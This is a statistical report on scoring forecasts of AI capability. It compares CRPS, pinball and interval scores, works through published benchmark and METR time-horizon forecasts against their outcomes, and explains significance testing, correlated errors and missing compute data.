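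An 80 percent interval score would probably have followed the CRPS here, because it equals ten times the sum of the pinball losses at the 10 and 90 percent quantiles, and the loss at the 90 percent quantile drove the change. But Merrill and colleagues compare the CRPS with threshold scores, not a point error, so their central result doesn't show that ranking the models by the error of their medians would have given a different order from the CRPS.

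The reversal might be weaker or disappear if errors were measured on a logarithmic scale, as in the last row of the example, where B has the lower loss. For their main game and measles results, Merrill and colleagues measure errors in the original units, so a few enormous overshoots can determine a model's average. They argue that a score should register the size of an overshoot when decisions depend on the tail.

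To find out what triggers the effect, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention reduced transmission. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62 in these series, but +0.61 in artificial series with linear growth and the same kind of drop. A break in the trend therefore reversed the ranking only when it followed accelerating growth, because the error from following the old trend then keeps multiplying.

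The pattern also appeared in real data. For 1,339 measles seasons in US states before the vaccine, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. This is the strongest real-world test because Merrill and colleagues included every season with adequate data, whether or not it had a dramatic peak. They chose the COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation examples knowing that the trend had broken, and found correlations between −0.54 and −0.67. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

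They also repeated the threshold test on the measles data at nine levels, from the 10 percent to the 90 percent quantile of the actual outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds but had worse CRPS. Since the CRPS adds up the threshold scores over every possible threshold, the loss must come mainly from levels above almost all the outcomes. Few evaluators would think to test those levels, but a forecaster whose upper quantile is far too high puts probability there.

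The general capability index combines many differences between models, so Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On the artificial epidemic series at the longest horizon, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41 percent of series for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger one. It never did so on linear series for either model.

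Telling the models what the data represented sometimes removed the problem. When the prompt named the country and starting date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although the models could describe the crises correctly when asked. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but then followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high. A point error would have shown that failure as clearly as the CRPS.

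## How do published capability forecasts score once the outcome is known?

Most published forecasts of AI capability give no interval, and many that give one are for dates that haven't arrived yet. The fullest set of trend forecasts with known outcomes is in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares six methods on past data, then uses one to forecast three benchmarks about a year ahead.

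### Six routes to a benchmark score

All six methods predict a benchmark score from either training compute or release date. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly from that input to the score. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the input, then an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

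The backtest used 38 language models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues ordered the models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored (or, for compute, no model with less compute).

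| Intermediate step | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 had the smallest typical error, about 8 percentage points, and forecasting from compute through Elo had the largest, about 20. Release date does well here partly because it reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. But when Pimpale and colleagues used each variable alone to predict the scores of all the models, not just the frontier ones, release date did worst, with an error of 0.146 against 0.102 for compute.

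The lead of 0.082 over 0.095 means little because frontier models are scarce by definition and some of the test windows lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, from date through Elo, for their real forecasts because nearly all frontier models have Elo ratings, while developers no longer publish the training compute of most of them.

### The forecasts for January 2026

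The three target benchmarks test AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, where a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts.

An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with a simple program for running the agent, and 62.2 percent with the best public program that used it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own simple setup and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best public results. They made only the low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench, which had no public high-elicitation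 data.

Epoch AI later reviewed the best results as of the end of 2025, which is close enough to compare with the January forecasts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The results are the best reported scores, so the high-elicitation forecasts are the fairer comparison. The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low. Their combined RMSE is 12 points, compared with 9.5 for the same route in the backtest. That is a modest increase for forecasts made 11 months ahead, although two benchmarks are too few to support much of a conclusion.

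The RE-Bench forecast was too low by 0.40, but part of that gap may come from elicitation, and the result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new practice of letting models reason at length before answering, so its forecasts might be too low. They were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench but too high on SWE-bench Verified.

They gave no intervals for these January scores, which rules out calculating an interval score. They did give 95 percent intervals for the dates when the best systems would reach fixed scores.

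### Trend forecasts with stated intervals

The errors and interval scores in the rest of this section were calculated for this report from the published forecasts and results. Two of the three date forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues have a dated outcome. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists a SWE-bench Verified score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no score above 80.9 percent for earlier models. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025.

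| Event | Central forecast | 95% interval | Outcome | Absolute error | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | March 2026 | Oct 2025 – Sept 2027 | April 2026 | 1 month | 23 months |
| RE-Bench reaches 1.0 | December 2026 | Aug 2025 – May 2033 | November 2025 | 13 months | 93 months |

Both intervals contain the outcome, so each score is the interval's width. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years and is of little use for planning, but a narrower one could have scored worse. For example, a 23-month interval from January 2026 to December 2027 would have missed the outcome by two months. At the 95 percent level, the penalty for a miss is 40 times its length, so the score would have been 23 + 80 = 103 months.

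The RE-Bench outcome is also the date of the first known success, and testers had not tried every model. If an untested system could already have reached 1.0 in June 2025, the true crossing came two months before the interval began, and the score should be 173 months. Pimpale and colleagues' third interval, for 90 percent on Cybench, runs from April 2026 to April 2029. A crossing within that interval would score 36 months, and an earlier one would add 40 months to the score for each month before April 2026.

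Donahue's own forecast shows how the two kinds of metric can give conflicting results for a single outcome. Donahue predicted METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview before METR published a measurement, by fitting a straight line from a combined benchmark score to the logarithm of the horizon. One version used all 19 models that had both a combined score and a time horizon, and the other used only the 14 released since OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Donahue refitted each version 1,000 times to random selections of 60 percent of its models and reported the middle 90 percent of the forecasts.

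| Fit | Central forecast | 90% range | Error if the horizon is 16 hours | Interval score if the horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 15.4 hours | 12.4 to 23.4 | 0.6 | 11.0 |
| 14 recent models | 17.8 hours | 14.5 to 21.5 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

At a horizon of 16 hours, the fit to all models has the smaller point error, and the fit to recent models has the better interval score. The recent fit has the better interval score for horizons between 14.3 and 21.7 hours and the smaller point error for horizons above 16.6. The recent fit is therefore better on both metrics between 16.6 and 21.7 hours, while the better fit depends on the metric between 14.3 and 16.6 hours and above 21.7.

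METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026. Which forecast has the lowest point error depends on whether the true horizon is above or below 16.6 hours. METR's measurements cannot settle this because they are unreliable above 16 hours.

Like bootstrap ranges, Donahue's ranges leave out the scatter of individual models around the line, so they are probably too narrow to serve as prediction intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, while the fit gave about 9.

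In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected an upper limit for the trend in the time horizon of OpenAI's models, with a 97.5th percentile of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because this forecast gives only one quantile, it can be scored with pinball loss but not with an interval score. METR intended it as a cautious bound for a risk assessment and assumed no algorithmic breakthrough.

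The same evaluation compared the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with forecasts from two earlier trends, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. The measurement fell between the two forecasts and inside the 95 percent intervals of both. Such a test has little power to distinguish the trends. Two trends that start together at those rates differ by a factor of only 1.6 after six months, while the measurement's 95 percent interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of 4.7. The trends would take about 21 months to differ by that much.

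One forecast with a stated range can be scored at the end of 2026. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In the following weeks, after METR's measurement for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

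The range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60 percent interval, so the interval score is its width plus five times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the horizon reaches 100 hours, the score is 25 + 5 × 60 = 325 hours, or 8.0 doublings if calculated on a logarithmic scale. But METR may have no tasks that can measure a horizon of 100 hours, and then the forecast will never get a reliable score.

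Cotra's post-mortem also shows how much a trend forecast depends on the period it is fitted to. If the time horizon is five hours at the start of 2026, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 gives a forecast of 16 hours at the end of the year. The doubling time since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone gives 54. An interval based only on the scatter around one of these trends would probably exclude the forecasts from the other two.

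### Human forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two tested how well systems recognize actions in video and classify images altered to fool them.

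| Benchmark, June 2022 | Forecast | Result | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points |
| Video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals, and the results for the other two benchmarks fell inside. MATH alone accounts for about 70 percent of the total absolute error. Its share of the total interval score must be larger, because the penalty for a result outside the interval is 20 times the distance between the result and the interval.

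Even without knowing its exact ends, we can say the MATH interval very likely scored worse than an interval from 0 to 100 percent, which contains no information and scores 100. An interval around 12.7 percent with an upper end of 30 percent would score at least 17.3 + 20 × 20.3, or about 423 points. The MATH interval would have scored better than 100 only if its upper end was above about 47 percent, which is very unlikely because the result lay far out in the tail of the forecast distribution.

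Some of the error may come from Hypermind's limit on how wide a distribution its users could enter. Some users would have stated more uncertainty about MMLU if they could have. The limit explains less of the error on MATH, because Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, did not use the full width allowed there and still missed.

The size of the error also depended on when the question closed. Google's Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Had it closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been about six points too high.

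Forecasts for the following year did better. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes the one-hour exercise that produced Steinhardt's forecasts, in which the research group looked up information, then made, discussed and revised forecasts. In June 2023, the MATH result of 69.6 percent fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Hypermind's new forecasts, made a month after Steinhardt's, again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin.

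On MATH, however, Hypermind had a narrower distribution than Steinhardt and still covered the result, so it probably had the better interval score there. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranked Hypermind last overall because of its miss on MMLU, and that miss would almost certainly have put it last on average interval score too.

The review also compared the forecasts with those from a tournament between AI experts and superforecasters, people who have forecast well on general questions. The superforecasters' early forecast for the record score on MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55 percent. By June 2023 the record was already 14.6 points above that, and a record cannot fall, so this quantile contributes at least 20 × 0.95 × 14.6, or about 277 points, to a 90 percent interval score. The superforecasters raised their forecast later in the tournament, after Minerva was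 released.

For the later forecasts, whose outcomes were not yet known, Steinhardt used the Metaculus crowd forecast from August 2023 as a stand-in. It gave a 25 percent chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15 percent chance that it would exceed the experts'. Both chances would have been 5 percent if the groups' 95th percentiles had matched the crowd's. This suggests that both groups were too cautious about progress, but the crowd forecast may also be wrong.

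### The 2025 survey

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed has many more forecasters but about the same number of outcomes. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people for end-of-2025 forecasts and let them add 80 percent intervals. Epoch AI's review reports how many of those intervals contained the result but not the intervals themselves, so interval scores can't be calculated from it.

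| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |

Pooled over the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated 80 percent. The 684 intervals cover only five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than their number suggests. Only about two in five respondents gave an interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Only 58 percent of the intervals for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion.

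Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecasts were slightly closer to the outcome than the survey's median forecasts on SWE-bench Verified (an error of 6 points against 7) and Cybench (16 against 20), but the survey was far closer on RE-Bench (0.03 against 0.40). Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so averaging them would not have removed the error on either benchmark.

Results can change after a forecast is due. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6 percent. For an 80 percent interval from 40 to 70 percent, the correction raises the interval score from 30 to 56 points, because the outcome now falls 2.6 points above the interval and the penalty at the 80 percent level is ten times that distance.

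### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

Statisticians often use the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, to compare two forecasting methods. For each target, take the score of model A minus the score of model B and call it d. The score can be an absolute error, an interval score or any other loss. With n targets, the test statistic is

d̄ / √(V/n)

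where d̄ is the average difference and V is its variance per target. If the targets are independent, V is the ordinary sample variance of d. If they come in time order and forecasts for neighbouring dates share errors, V also includes twice the covariances between neighbouring differences. With many targets, a statistic beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the two models were equally good on average. With seven independent targets, a more suitable limit from the t distribution is 2.45.

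Suppose A's narrower intervals score better than B's by c on every target except one, where A misses and scores worse by X. If we use the sample variance, the statistic simplifies to

(X − (n − 1)c) / (X + c)

Suppose model A's interval score is better than model B's by c on six of seven targets, but A misses the seventh and scores worse there by X. The paired t-statistic for B's lead is (X − 6c)/(X + c), which is always below 1. With c = 0.5 and X = 5, B's average score is better by 0.29, but the statistic is only 0.36. If A's miss were a thousand times as large, B's lead would be far larger, but the statistic would still be below 1. One bad miss can therefore decide which model ranks first on 90 percent intervals, but it cannot make the difference significant.

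Two equally good models will often differ by one miss, which then determines which ranks higher. If a model's 90 percent intervals have the right coverage and the seven targets are independent, the model has a 48 percent chance of no misses, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 15 percent chance of more.

The test also assumes that the expected difference between the models is the same for every target, or at least does not drift. That assumption is doubtful for extrapolation. In the seven-run example, the straight line scored better than the flexible curve at one power of ten beyond the data but worse at three. An average over both distances would not describe the difference at either one. Testing each distance separately would fix this but leave even fewer targets in each test.

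Records of human forecasts are larger but can also be inconclusive. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters leaned towards predicting faster progress.

### Errors that targets share

A mistake about a system's general capability affects the forecasts for all benchmarks, so the benchmarks do not give independent evidence about a forecasting method. In the framework of Ho and colleagues, a system's score on every benchmark depends on the same capability value. Suppose a forecaster underestimates that value by half a logit and predicts scores of 50, 70 and 85 percent on three benchmarks with equal slopes. The true scores are then about 62, 79 and 90 percent, so one mistake has made all three forecasts too low.

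If the errors on every pair of targets have correlation ρ, n targets give an estimate of the average error only as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent targets would. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are equivalent to 1.7 independent targets and 20 to 1.9, and no number of benchmarks would be equivalent to more than two. The actual correlation is unknown, but the 2025 results show that it is below 1, because the trend forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench.

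Dependence between outcomes also weakens the evidence that the 2022 forecasts were overconfident. Two of the four outcomes fell outside their 90 percent intervals. If the outcomes were independent, calibrated intervals would miss at least two of them only about 5 percent of the time. But both misses were on language-model benchmarks where progress was faster than expected. If we count them as one surprise among three independent targets, calibrated intervals would miss at least one target about 27 percent of the time.

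Model families cause a similar problem, because a curve that is too low for one member of a family is often too low for the others. A paired bootstrap that resamples whole families takes account of this:

1. For each target, calculate the difference between the two extrapolation models' scores.
2. Group the differences by model family.
3. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as before, and keep all the differences from each family that comes up.
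4. Calculate the average difference, and repeat a few thousand times.

The middle 95 percent of the averages gives an interval for the true difference. Pairing the scores helps because both models are scored against the same outcome, so the effect of an unusually hard target or a faulty measurement partly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Resampling by family avoids counting models from the same family as independent evidence.

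Suppose there are 12 targets from three families, with four targets each. The average differences for the families are −0.6, −0.4 and 1.6, with almost no variation within each family. The overall average is 0.2. Treating the 12 targets as independent gives a standard error of 0.30, while using the three family averages gives 0.70.

With three families, however, the bootstrap has too little to resample, because there are only ten different selections, ignoring order. If all three families favoured model A, every selection would too, and the bootstrap would wrongly suggest certainty. A simpler check is to calculate how often all the families would favour the same model by chance if each were equally likely to favour either. That probability is 25 percent for three families and falls below 5 percent only with six or more.

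Grouping by family also leaves out other sources of shared error. METR uses a similar method for its time horizons, resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR notes that the errors for different models are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, the horizons of every family will be too long. Resampling the families cannot reveal this error, because every family is measured on the same tasks.

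### Too few systems with both measurements

Testing forecasts of capability from compute requires systems with public data on both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked 62 selected systems, using records up to 12 August 2026, and found compute estimates for 43 and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven.

All 35 systems with downloadable weights have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. The most capable recent systems therefore drop out, although they would make the best targets for a distant extrapolation. Withholding the latest three of the seven usable systems would leave four to fit the curve.

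Costa chose the 62 systems for this analysis, so the proportions do not describe all AI systems. Developers know their own training compute and may be able to run much better tests in private. But outside researchers must rely on the public record, and they cannot safely treat missing compute values as random, because disclosure varies by developer and date.

The scale used to measure capability also changes. In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with the change, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither system had changed.

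A new measurement can also worsen a forecast's score. A 90 percent interval of 90 to 180 minutes for GPT-5 covers the old measurement and scores 1.0 doublings. The new measurement is a quarter of a doubling above the interval, which raises the score to 6.0 doublings.

The change affects extrapolations even more than single measurements. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Extending the trend one year from GPT-5's horizon gives 10.7 hours on the old version and 24.6 on the new one. Two forecasters who use the same method on different versions would disagree by a factor of 2.3, so a forecast made on one version needs to be converted before it is scored on the other.

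Costa estimated such a conversion from seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Omitting any one system gave a slope between 1.126 and 1.275. Two systems one doubling apart on the old version are therefore about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one, so adding a constant to the old logarithms isn't enough. The uncertainty in the slope also adds to the uncertainty in the converted forecast.

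Much of the public evidence also comes from METR. Its measurements with the new tasks account for 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's record. These 52 findings share tasks and methods, so they are not independent checks on a forecast.

A more precise conversion would need more systems measured on both versions. Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25 percent. Detecting a difference of 10 percent would take about 31 systems with the same spread and noise. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its first version, partly because some of the others were no longer available to test.
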